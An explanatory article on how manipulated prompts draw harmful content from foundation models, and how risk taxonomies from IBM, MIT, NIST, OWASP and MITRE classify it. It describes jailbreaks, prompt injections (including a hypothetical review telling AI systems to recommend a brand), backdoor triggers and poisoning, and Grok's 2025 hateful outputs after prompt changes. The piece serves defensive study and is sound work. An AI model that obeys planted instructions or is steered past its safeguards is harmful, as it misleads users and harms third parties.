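# Harmful content from manipulated prompts: an inference-time risk of foundation models

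## What happens when a deployed model answers a prompt?

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, such as chatbots, coding tools and image generators. ChatGPT and Claude both run on foundation models. The companies behind these models train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. People can still get harmful content out of a model through prompt manipulation, which means shaping any part of the input so that the model produces output its developer or provider meant to prevent. They don't need access to the model's inner workings to do this.

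The risk arises at inference, when a trained model runs on an input and returns an output. *AI Risk Atlas*, by Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues at IBM (2025), groups AI risks by where they originate, and inference is one of its four categories.

### Training sets the weights

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Its output for a given text depends on its weights, the numbers (often many billions) that training adjusts.

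The developer first pretrains the model on an enormous collection of text by having it predict each token from the ones before. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. Over many batches, the model learns a wide range of facts and skills, including some that nobody would choose to share. For example, a model that learns chemistry from textbooks also learns some dangerous chemistry. At this stage, the model continues whatever text it gets and has no particular tendency to refuse.

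Developers then keep working on the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), improvements in capability increasingly come from "post-training". This term covers both refining a model for specific tasks, which changes its weights, and letting it use more computing power while it writes an answer, which does not.

In refusal training, the developer gathers requests that the model should refuse and adjusts its weights to make refusals more likely and harmful answers less likely. Methods differ mostly in who judges the answers. Early methods used human feedback to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only humans could provide good enough feedback at first, but better AI models later made it possible to use AI feedback as well. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has the model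 do part of the judging. In its "Constitutional AI" method, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the model critiques and revises its own responses during training against a written set of principles.

This kind of training can improve a model's behaviour in situations quite different from the training examples. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reports training a model on a small set of chat transcripts in which the model advises a user about an ethical dilemma. This cut the rate of misbehaviour to zero in a test where the model faced a dilemma itself and could act on it through software tools. That is a developer's own result on one test, so it is evidence that safety training can generalise but little evidence of how often it does. However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that its models still fall short of their intended behaviour partly because training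 never covers every situation that arises in real use.

A deployer, which may be the developer or another company that pays for access, then puts the model into a product and adds other components. OpenAI counts custom instructions, memory, monitoring and policy enforcement as parts of the product that lie outside the model. Filters that screen prompts and answers are also outside it. None of these components changes the model's weights, which are set before a user opens a chat window and are the same when it closes. A developer can later train a new version with new weights, and everything below then applies to that version.

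### One answer, token by token

When a user presses "send", the application first assembles the context, everything the model reads before answering. In a chat product, this usually includes a system prompt (standing instructions the deployer places before the user's messages), the conversation so far, and any documents or search results the product has fetched. OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, presents the context as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. The application attaches these labels, which the model cannot do. Software then converts the whole list into a sequence of tokens. If a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the model's length limit, the software drops part of it and gives priority to the newest and most relevant material, and the user may never notice.

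The model computes a probability for each token that could come next. A sampling step picks one of them at random, weighted by those probabilities. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends the answer or reaches a length limit. Some models first write out reasoning that the user does not see, and they generate it in the same way.

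Tools add a second loop around this one. A model that can search the web may include a call to the search tool in its output. The application runs the search and appends the results to the context, and the model starts generating again. A single question can lead to many such rounds.

The mathematics is short. Write c for the context and y for an answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to the last. Then

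p(y | c) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token given the context, times the probability of its second token given the context and the first token, and so on to the end. The model's weights are part of p and are fixed, so the function is the same for every user and every question. Only the context c varies, so a person who wants a different answer from the same model has to change c.

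A toy example with invented numbers shows how much the context can change an answer's probability. A customer asks a shop's chatbot when the shop closes, and nothing in the context gives the opening hours. The model might assign a probability of 0.3 to "Five" as the first token and 0.8 to "o'clock" after it, so the answer "Five o'clock" has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The deployer then adds a line to the system prompt giving the hours as nine to five. Without any retraining, the probability of "Five" rises to 0.95, and that of the whole answer rises to 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76.

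A refusal such as "Sorry, I can't help with that" is a string of tokens, like any other output. Refusal training makes such strings very probable when the context contains a harmful request. It lowers the probability of other responses, often to almost zero, but the model can still produce them, and a change in the context can raise their probability again.

Sampling also adds some randomness to a model's responses. In *Explained*, a newspaper explainer on jailbreaks, Kumari cites Microsoft's point that language models may respond differently to similar inputs. A claim that a model "refuses" a request is therefore a claim about how often it refuses, and a single refusal in testing doesn't show that it always will.

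The fixed weights also limit how far the effects of a manipulated prompt can spread. *Claude’s Constitution*, which describes the character and behaviour Anthropic wants from its model, notes that Claude can lack persistent memory and can run as many instances at once. What a user does in one conversation does not affect the parallel ones. Products with a memory feature are a partial exception because they save text from one conversation and insert it into the context of later ones, though the weights still do not change.

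Many image models instead start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps, using the text prompt to guide each step. Their weights also stay fixed during this process.

### Who writes the context

From here on, "developer" means whoever trains the model, "deployer" means whoever offers it in a product, "user" means whoever prompts it, and "third party" means anyone else the output affects. OpenAI's Model Spec, however, calls the deployer a "developer", meaning a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models, and Anthropic calls the equivalent customer an "operator".

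Hardly any context has a single author. Take a shoe shop that has put an assistant on its website:

| Part of the context | Who writes it | What it might hold |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's message, in some products | Developer | General rules for every conversation |
| System prompt | Deployer | An instruction to discuss only shoes; the opening hours |
| User's messages | User | A question about boot sizes |
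| Documents and tool results | Anyone able to write to the source | Customer reviews, suppliers' web pages |
| Earlier replies | The model | Its previous answers about boots |

Developers train their models to give these parts different weight. OpenAI ranks its own rules highest, then the deployer's instructions, then the user's. By default, it gives tool results and quoted text no authority. Anthropic sets out a similar but looser order of trust, and wants Claude to treat instructions inside a document or search result as information about that document. It also expects Claude to follow a deployer's odd-looking instructions when a business reason is plausible. Its example is an airline whose system prompt forbids discussing the weather, presumably so that customers do not take the chatbot's remarks as a forecast of delays.

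The model follows this ranking only as reliably as it has learned it. Every part of the context reaches the model as tokens in one sequence. OpenAI warns deployers that if they paste in outside text without marking it off, the model can have extreme difficulty distinguishing that text from the deployer's own instructions. A model served through an application also cannot determine whether the deployer and the user are the same person. Anthropic tells Claude to be suspicious of any unverified message that claims to come from Anthropic, since people may imitate the company to manipulate the model.

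Each row of the table shows a place where manipulation can enter. The user is the most obvious source, but a deployer can also use the system prompt to request things the developer forbids. Under OpenAI's rules, neither can override the most basic prohibitions. The documents row is the most open to manipulation because the shop does not know who writes its reviews.

### What counts as harmful content

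Developers' rules differ in detail, but they commonly prohibit instructions for serious crime, sexual images of real people, hate and harassment, material for fraud, encouragement of self-harm, and malicious code. OpenAI's list also includes extremist propaganda, private personal data, and political messages aimed at a particular person or group. These kinds of content cause harm in different ways, which affects how to measure the harm.

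Some content harms people directly. Hateful text about a religious or ethnic group demeans its members when they read it, and a message that encourages a desperate person towards self-harm can harm them as they read it. Such output also harms the people whose job is to review it. When Anthropic explained an earlier version of its constitution, it listed as a benefit of AI supervision that fewer people would have to view "disturbing, traumatic content". A sexual image of a real person wrongs the person depicted even if she never sees it. OpenAI says it is exploring ways to permit erotica for adults while strictly prohibiting sexual deepfakes, and it bans sexual content involving minors in every circumstance. Harassment depends more on consent. Under OpenAI's rules, a user may ask the model to mock him for his baldness, and the model should do so.

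Other content, such as malicious code or instructions for making a weapon, causes harm only when someone uses it. The level of detail matters a great deal for this kind of content. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, a model may confirm that the Ebola virus is on the United States' list of regulated pathogens but may not explain how to produce more of the virus.

Material for fraud is harder to identify, since the text may look ordinary. The same well-written payment reminder can accompany a real invoice or a fake one. OpenAI acknowledges that scams and spam are difficult to address through the model's behaviour, because the violation lies in what people do with the content afterwards, and it deals with them mainly through usage policies and controls around the model. Similarly, OpenAI says the model should tell a shopkeeper which shoplifting methods to look out for, although a thief could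 ask the same question and get the same list. It classes that outcome as human misuse.

A judge can learn a good deal from the text alone when the content harms its readers. If the content causes harm only if someone acts on it, the judge also needs evidence about who has it and what they could already have done without it.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People often confuse two forms of prompt manipulation, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is manipulation by the user that gets past a model's safeguards, meaning anything intended to prevent harmful output. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that someone other than the user or deployer has planted in material the model processes.

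Suppose a shoe shop's system prompt limits its assistant to discussing shoes. A customer who wants to talk about last night's football disguises his question until the assistant gives him the score. This is a harmless example of a jailbreak, in which the user wants a forbidden answer and writes the text that produces it.

Suppose a customer asks the assistant which walking boots are best. The assistant looks through the reviews, one of which contains a line telling AI systems to recommend a certain brand. The assistant recommends that brand because of this prompt injection, and the customer, who did nothing wrong, doesn't know that the advice was manipulated. OpenAI gives a similar example in which a model has to classify blog comments as spam or not spam, and one comment includes a statement, addressed to any language model reading it, that the comment is definitely not spam.

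Simon Willison, a software developer, chose the name "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command to the database behind it. Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces the distinction he draws. He uses "jailbreaking" for attacks on the safety filters built into the model itself, and "prompt injection" for attacks on applications that join trusted text from the application's builder and untrusted text from somebody else in one prompt.

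Willison's definition depends on whether texts are joined, so it also covers a user who types something into an application to override the builder's instructions, arguably including the football fan. A definition based on authorship would classify his prompt as a jailbreak and reserve "prompt injection" for text planted by outsiders. Willison's definition suits a programmer looking for weaknesses in the software, since the flaw is the same whoever exploits it. The definition based on authorship makes it clearer who is attacking whom, because the user manipulates the model in a jailbreak but is often the target of an injection.

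## What makes a risk an inference-time risk rather than a training-time one?

Jailbreaks and prompt injections do not change a model's weights, but training produced those weights, so it also contributes to the harm. Two tests help separate the prompt's contribution from training's.

### Two tests

The input test varies the input while keeping the model's weights fixed. If the harm appears with only some inputs, the input is part of the cause. The training test gives the same input to models that were trained differently, and if only some of them produce the harm, training is part of the cause.

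Without a fair comparison, every output would pass both tests, because any model is harmless if nobody prompts it and an untrained model produces only gibberish. The input test should compare the manipulated prompt with the same request put plainly. The training test should compare the model with another that a developer could realistically have built, such as one with stronger refusal training or one trained without the dangerous chemistry.

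Harmful output from a manipulated prompt passes both tests. Suppose two models differ only in their refusal training, and testers send each of them the same harmful request many times, in a plain form and in a manipulated form. With invented numbers, the share of harmful answers might look like this:

| | Plain request | Manipulated request |
|---|---|---|
| Model with weak refusal training | 2% | 60% |
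| Model with strong refusal training | 1% | 5% |

Manipulating the prompt raises the rate from 2% to 60% without any change to the weights (top row), and stronger refusal training cuts it from 60% to 5% on the same manipulated prompt (right-hand column). The harm can't be divided neatly between the prompt and the training. Compared with the safest combination, at 1%, manipulation alone adds 4 percentage points and weaker training alone adds 1, but together they add 59. The other 54 points appear only when a weakly trained model receives a manipulated prompt.

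So the label "inference-time" refers to the stage at which the attacker acts, and cannot mean that the prompt is the only cause. NIST (2025), the United States' standards agency, classifies attacks on AI partly by this stage. Altering training data counts as a training-stage attack, while altering the input to a finished model counts as a deployment-stage attack. Bagehorn and colleagues similarly sort risks by where they originate. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) classify risks by whether they occur before or after deployment. They concede that their scheme of causes is a simplification, since many risks emerge from interactions between human decisions and the behaviour of AI systems.

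### Hard cases

Backdoors are the hardest case to classify. An attacker adds doctored examples to the training data, and the model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in the context. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a trigger in text can be a token, a sentence or even a writing style. A backdoor passes both tests, since the harm disappears if either nobody supplies the trigger or the developer trains on clean data. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks on predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast) that require control of both the training data and the later input.

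A backdoor is still a training-time risk, because the trigger does nothing unless someone has tampered with the training. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) defines poisoning as an attack in which someone modifies part of the training process. A jailbreak, by contrast, exploits a weakness that nobody planted. Ordinary testing won't reveal a backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger. Backdoors can also survive later safety training, according to *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025). Research cited in that paper found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models and their training sets grow, so adding more clean data gives little protection.

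Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a much smaller dataset. It changes the model's weights, so its risks are training-time risks, even though it often takes place after release and a scheme based on dates would probably class them as "post-deployment". A prompt that the original model refused may get an answer from the fine-tuned one. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes an attacker who supplies the fine-tuning data and uses it to weaken a model's safeguards or hide a trigger in the model.

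Many products keep a document store, search it for each question, and add the relevant passages to the context. If an attacker plants a document there, it can affect every user whose question retrieves it, perhaps for months. Text planted in an assistant's memory can persist in the same way. These attacks resemble poisoned training, and the attacker may act long before the victim types anything, but they are inference-time risks because the deployer can stop the harm by deleting the text, without retraining the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat document stores and memory as a stage separate from both training and prompting. The defences they recommend include approved lists of sources, labels showing where each passage came from, and separate memories for separate users.

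Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone run the models on their own hardware without the filters and monitoring in the developer's product. Removing a filter changes neither the weights nor the context, so both tests also have to hold the surrounding product fixed. Manipulating a downloaded model's prompts exploits an inference-time risk, while fine-tuning away its refusals exploits a training-time one. The developer can do very little about either, because it can't add a filter to someone else's computer or recall the copies. Its last good opportunity to reduce these risks is before release, while it still controls the training.

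Finally, a model may produce harmful content in reply to a plain request. Since there is no attacker whose position could settle whether the risk is an inference-time or a training-time one, the training test is the more informative of the two. For example, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked roughly twenty versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok to rate the scientific credibility of a claim from 0 to 100. Mainstream biologists reject the claim, which stretches real evolutionary theory into an argument that migration erodes an ethnic group's genetic interests.

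In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored this claim 15 every time. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 74.8 over twenty runs, while the older Grok 3 gave it 30. All the models scored a basic statement of evolutionary consensus close to 100 and a long-refuted one close to 0, so a general lack of biology knowledge doesn't explain the gap. Scarso and colleagues sent these prompts through each company's API, the interface that programmers use, which avoids most of the components in a consumer product. A company can still add components behind its API, so using one only approximates the training test.

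### Grok in May and July 2025

Even when a user's request is ordinary, another part of the context can also lead to harmful output. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok, a chatbot that posts public replies on the social network X when users tag it. Twice in 2025, sudden changes to Grok's instructions led to offensive output. The two episodes come close to an accidental test of how changing only the input affects a model's output.

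According to xAI's account, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, someone modified Grok's system prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Czopek (2025), in *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a description that experts reject, in replies to questions about baseball, animals and taxes. When one user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, Grok's reply didn't mention baseball.

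xAI attributed all this to the prompt and did not mention any change to the model, though VentureBeat complained that the company gave no technical detail about the modification. The evidence covers only part of Grok's output that month. Grok also claimed to be "skeptical" of the Holocaust's death toll, and according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI had not clarified whether the same modification was responsible.

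The July episode is messier because xAI made several changes within a few days. On 4 July, Musk announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly". Czopek reports that over that weekend xAI updated Grok's published system prompt, telling it to assume that media viewpoints are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) adds that the prompt required Grok to substantiate such claims. According to the statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to separate code late on 7 July also accidentally fed the bot old, discarded instructions.

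On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated an antisemitic meme about Jewish surnames. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one component at a time to see which matters, and traced the behaviour to instructions to be blunt, match the tone of the post Grok was answering, and reply as a human would. By xAI's account, these instructions led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused. The relevant text in Grok's context therefore came from both xAI's old instructions and X users' posts. Musk put more weight on the users, saying that Grok had been too eager to please and be manipulated.

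It is unclear whether the model changed too. xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in KOST 103.5, *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025), and Grok 4 replaced Grok 3 on 9 July, a day too late to explain the posts. But in its first statement, xAI had mentioned updating the model in response to what users found (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi doubted that the new line about political incorrectness could have caused all this, and suspected that xAI had also fine-tuned the model.

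That post came out before xAI's full explanation, in which the company blamed different lines, so the objection is now somewhat weaker. thezvi also relayed reports that Grok's private chat, unlike the public bot, behaved normally. A fault in the public bot's instructions would explain this difference, but so would the public bot running on its own fine-tuned model. The instructions seem to have been the main change that night, though the claim that nothing else changed relies on xAI's own investigation.

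Outsiders have since come closer to a proper input test. The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using the system prompts that xAI had used on X at different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that a business version of Grok, which runs without those prompts, gave much more neutral answers. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the public version's answers to the right on more than half the questions. About a third of its answers had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), so the prompts gave xAI only loose control. The Times measured political slant rather than harmful content, but if the model behind the API stayed the same throughout, the prompts caused the changes in slant.

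Scarso and colleagues found a similar shift that autumn. In late October and early November 2025, the web version of Grok 4 scored their pseudo-scientific claim anywhere from 10 to 92, with a mean of 33.2. When they repeated the test on 8–11 November, the scores ranged from 70 to 75. Between the two tests, Musk had shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts. The mean score through the API, which serves as a control, stayed at 24.8 over the same period. This suggests that something around the model had changed rather than the model itself. It isn't proof, because Scarso and colleagues couldn't see which version of the model answered on the web.

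### Who can act, and how quickly

The main argument for keeping the distinction is that the two kinds of risk differ in who can fix them and how much work the fix takes. Only someone who holds the weights can retrain a model, and retraining takes data, computing power and a new round of testing. A deployer can change an instruction or add a filter without any of that. Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune that a new system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update.

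xAI's handling of Grok 4 shows the difference in speed. Soon after the launch, users noticed that the model often searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. When someone asked for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" meme that its predecessor had inspired, and gave that as its name. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) records that xAI changed the system prompt within days of the release, while a fix to the underlying model was still "in the works".

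The attacker's position also suggests where to look for a defence. Against people who tamper with training data, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list records of where the data came from, signed datasets and scans for poison. Against people who send manipulative prompts, they list limits on the number of requests, filters on the output and monitoring for abuse. But a defence does not always act at the same stage as the attack. Their defences against manipulative prompts also include refusal training, which changes the weights. A developer that relied only on filters against inference-time attacks would give up this defence, which is one of the better ones. Similarly, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* includes methods for defending against a backdoor planted during training by spotting its trigger in the inputs to the finished model.

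Because prompts are easy to change, they also make it easy to do damage. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond. In May, whoever altered Grok's prompt got around xAI's review process. A repair made in the prompt is also easy to undo. The Decoder reports that on 15 July, a week after the Hitler posts, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

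Critics' more basic objection is that the distinction excuses weak training. When xAI called the cause independent of the model, it implied that the model itself was sound. But if a few lines about bluntness and tone can make a chatbot praise Hitler, its safety training can't have been very robust. In Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, pointed to the unfiltered online data on which developers first train such models. Mahadevan noted that Grok's training data included posts from X. And thezvi was confident that adding the line about political incorrectness to the system prompts of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have caused nothing similar.

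In a letter to xAI, members of Congress also asked whether evaluations before the May and July updates had shown any sign that the model could produce antisemitic output and, if so, why xAI had released the updates anyway (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

"Inference-time" describes when somebody acted and doesn't imply that the training was good enough. Harmful behaviour can be triggered at inference time even if weak training made it possible. The critics' real complaint is that xAI reported only a test of the inputs. Its ablations varied the instructions and kept the model the same, so they could show which lines set off the behaviour but not whether a better-trained model would have resisted them. Giving the same instructions and threads to several companies' models would test that.

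This reply seems right to me as a defence of the concept but less reassuring in practice, because a company can choose which test to run and which result to publish. xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts after the May episode, but the instructions it blamed in July came in through other code, so anyone checking the published prompt would probably have missed them.

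## How do risk taxonomies classify harmful content produced by manipulated prompts?

A risk taxonomy sorts possible attacks, failures and harms into categories. Companies use taxonomies to check products before launch, and researchers use them to compare incidents. Harmful content from a manipulated prompt is hard to classify because it involves both an attack on a model and a harmful output, which most taxonomies list separately.

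### IBM's AI Risk Atlas

IBM's atlas is for companies considering using AI. Bagehorn and colleagues describe it as a conversation starter. A company decides which entries apply to its intended use and plans how to address them with software, human oversight or both. It can also document the risks that don't apply, which helps it show later that it considered them.

Each entry has a type, the category in which IBM thinks the risk originates. In March 2025, Bagehorn and colleagues listed four types: training data, inference, output and non-technical. Non-technical risks include unclear legal accountability and job losses. Their July version adds a fifth type, agentic, for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks with some autonomy. The July counts add up to 95 risks: 16 for training data, 18 for inference, 21 for output, 18 non-technical and 22 agentic. An undated description on the website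 of IBM's mapping tool still lists four types.

Within each type, IBM groups the entries by "dimension", such as privacy, fairness or misuse. Each entry also has a descriptor, defined in IBM's online overview of the atlas, that relates the risk to older kinds of AI. A "traditional" risk, such as data poisoning, applies to older models as well as generative ones. An "amplified" risk may also apply to older models, but generative AI makes it worse. A "specific" risk, such as jailbreaking, is new with generative AI. The July version adds equivalent labels for risks that agents amplify or create.

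The descriptors involve some judgement. In March, IBM labelled "nonconsensual use", its entry for deepfakes of people who haven't agreed to them, as "amplified". In July it relabelled it as "specific" without changing the definition.

Five entries matter most for manipulated prompts, and IBM labels all of them specific to generative AI. The last column summarises IBM's "concern" field, which explains why each risk matters.

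| Entry | Type | What it covers | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | Inference | Attempts to break through a model's guardrails in order to perform restricted actions | The attacker can change the model's behaviour and benefit |
| Prompt injection attack | Inference | Forcing unexpected output by manipulating the structure, instructions or information in a prompt | The attacker can change the model's behaviour and benefit |
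| Harmful output | Output | Language that leads to physical harm, including overtly violent and covertly dangerous statements | Immediate physical harm, or prejudices that might lead to harm later |
| Spreading toxicity | Output | Intentional use of a model to generate hateful, abusive, profane or obscene content | The well-being of the people who receive it |
| Harmful code generation | Output | Code that causes harm or unintentionally affects other systems | Running the code might open vulnerabilities in IT systems |

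If a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get an abusive message for his neighbour, the manipulation belongs under jailbreaking, an inference risk, and the message belongs under spreading toxicity, an output risk. Both entries are correct because they describe the method and its result. But a company that counts incidents by type would count this one twice, and one that consulted only the output entries could miss the attack.

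The overlap arises because IBM treats output as a source of risk, although the output type actually groups risks by where the harm becomes visible. An abusive message appears in the output, but its causes are the prompt and the training, as the input and training tests show.

An incident involving an agent can fit three types of entry. For example, if someone plants instructions on a website and an agent reads them and writes a malicious program, the incident fits an inference entry for instructions hidden in outside data, an output entry for harmful code, and an agentic entry for attacks on the external resources that agents rely on.

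IBM also draws the line between jailbreaking and prompt injection differently from the authorship-based definition, under which only text planted by outsiders counts as injection. IBM's *Prompt injection attack risk for AI* illustrates the risk with a user who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden system prompt, with no planted text involved. IBM makes that distinction at a lower level, with one entry for "direct instructions" attacks and another for "indirect instructions" attacks, in which the instructions sit in external data such as a website. Several of its narrower entries on prompt attacks describe what most people would call jailbreaks, but jailbreaking is in a separate dimension, "model behavior manipulation". Most jailbreaks therefore fit at least two inference entries, not counting any for the output.

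### Whose losses count as a concern

IBM has revised its jailbreaking entry. In the 7 February 2025 version of *Jailbreaking risk for AI*, IBM filed jailbreaking under "multi-category" and described it as new to generative AI. IBM was concerned that jailbreaking benefits attackers, and it also warned that "business entities can face fines, reputational harm, and other legal consequences" if they did not control the risk properly. An undated version words the description differently but warns of the same business losses.

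By 19 June, IBM had moved the entry to its present dimension and deleted the sentence about businesses. The remaining concern is that jailbreaking can alter a model's behaviour and benefit the attacker. This is a strange concern for a company's risk register because it doesn't mention any loss. A risk manager has to look up the output entries to find out what harm a jailbreak might do.

Neither dated version mentions the people harmed by the content, although both illustrate the risk with a study in which researchers got chatbots to produce biased, false and toxic text. In July 2025, six of the atlas's narrower entries on prompt attacks, including those for direct and indirect instructions, did include a sentence warning that the content may harm "the user or others", but the general entries for jailbreaking and prompt injection did not.

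IBM has since edited the atlas. It last modified several entries on 22 October, according to data it loaded into its mapping tool in November 2025. One of these entries covers evasion attacks, which slightly alter an input so that a model gets the answer wrong. The atlas puts them in the same dimension as jailbreaking. The entry's type, descriptor and concern are the same as in July, so at least that part of the scheme seems stable.

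### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Slattery and colleagues, in a project led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected existing taxonomies and coded the risks in them. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 documents, counting each category or subcategory in a document as one risk. Each entry in their database is therefore one document's description of a risk, and the same risk can appear dozens of times in different words.

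They code each entry's causes by asking who or what causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and when it occurs:

| Question | Possible codes |
|---|---|
| Entity | Human; AI; other |
| Intent | Intentional; unintentional; other |
| Timing | Pre-deployment; post-deployment; other |

Each entry gets exactly one code per row. "Other" covers ambiguous descriptions and risks that fall between the options, such as harm that arises from the interaction between a person and an AI system.

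Slattery and colleagues could code 1,480 of the 1,725 entries (86%) in this way. Another 136 contained too little information, and 87 did not fit their definition of a risk. One source, for example, had a heading about regulation but never explained how regulation was a risk. Some of the remaining descriptions were too broad.

A second scheme sorts entries into seven domains by their effects, and the team could place 1,506 entries in it. Risks from manipulated prompts fall under several of its subdomains, so a search of only one will miss part of the problem. Attacks that make an AI system produce unsafe output belong to subdomain 2.2, on security vulnerabilities, within the domain of privacy and security. Hate speech and other toxic content that users encounter belong to 1.2. Weapons and malicious software belong to 4.2, while 4.3 covers fraud and targeted manipulation, including "humiliating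 or sexual imagery".

Entries about jailbreaks from different papers don't all get the same timing code, although the natural coding for a jailbreak is human, intentional and post-deployment. PromptRiskDB, a website that displays the repository's entries, lists the timing of one entry, *Security*, as "other". It lists *Jailbreak in LLM Malicious Use* and a third entry as "post-deployment".

The entry coded "other" for timing comes from a source that treats jailbreaks, backdoors and model poisoning as a single security risk. Poisoning happens during training and jailbreaks happen afterwards, so no single time fits. The other two entries cover jailbreaks alone. The timing code depends on how broadly the original paper defined its category, so the coders probably did not disagree about when jailbreaks happen. For the same reason, it is risky to count each code in the database as a separate finding.

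Broad categories also affect the advice people get. PromptRiskDB lists 25 possible defences for the entry that combines jailbreaks with poisoning, and 13 for the narrower entry on prompt attacks. The 25 include cleaning the training data, which helps protect against poisoning but does little to stop a user who manipulates a prompt. A deployer who looked up "jailbreaking" and found the broad entry could spend effort on a defence against a different attack.

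### NIST, OWASP and MITRE

The 2025 edition of NIST's AI 100-2 is a taxonomy of attacks. It sorts them by stage and by the attacker's objective, capabilities and knowledge. For generative AI, one of the objectives is misuse, in which the attacker wants to get around the restrictions an owner has placed on a system. The taxonomy separates direct prompting attacks by users from indirect prompt injection by outsiders.

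AI 600-1, a 2024 guide to managing the risks of generative AI, lists twelve risks, most of which are kinds of harm. Two are especially relevant to harmful content. As reproduced by IBM, one covers easier production of violent, radicalising, threatening or hateful material and of recommendations to self-harm or break the law. The other covers obscene, degrading or abusive imagery, including sexual images of children and nonconsensual intimate images of adults. Both definitions concern how easily people can produce and obtain the content, so they apply whether or not the user had to manipulate the prompt.

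OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks the ten most important weaknesses in applications built on language models. Prompt injection is first in the 2025 edition, and OWASP uses the term broadly enough to include jailbreaking. The list's readers are mostly people who build and secure applications, and it has no general entry for hateful or sexual content.

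MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems, organised by the steps of an attack. A "tactic" is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given step, such as getting past a defence, and a "technique" is a way of achieving it. ATLAS lists jailbreaking and prompt injection as separate techniques, and harm to people or organisations outside the system as a possible impact at the end of an attack.

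### One incident under every scheme

Suppose that an office worker asks an image tool for a sexual picture of a colleague. The tool refuses. He manipulates the prompt until it produces the picture, which he then sends to two friends. The colleague has never used the tool and knows nothing about it. No official body has coded this invented case, but the published definitions point to the following codes:

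| Scheme | What it mainly sorts by | Likely code |
|---|---|---|
| IBM AI Risk Atlas | Supposed origin of the risk | Jailbreaking (inference); nonconsensual use and spreading toxicity (output) |
| MIT repository, causes | Entity, intent and timing | Human; intentional; post-deployment |
| MIT repository, domains | Harm or hazard | 2.2 for the attack; 4.3 for the picture |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Stage and attacker's objective, among others | Deployment stage; direct prompting attack; misuse |
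| NIST AI 600-1 | Mostly harm | Obscene, degrading or abusive content |
| OWASP list | Weakness in the application | Prompt injection |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's tactic and technique | Jailbreak, with external harm as the impact |

OWASP and MITRE wrote their entries for language models, so the entries apply only loosely to image tools unless a language model interprets the prompt first.

The codes record different facts about the case. OWASP's code shows that the tool's defences failed but not that there was a victim, because the case would get the same code if the worker had obtained a forged invoice instead of a sexual picture. The NIST AI 600-1 code shows roughly what happened to the colleague, but it would be the same if the tool had produced the picture at the first request, so it doesn't show whether the tool had any safeguards to get past.

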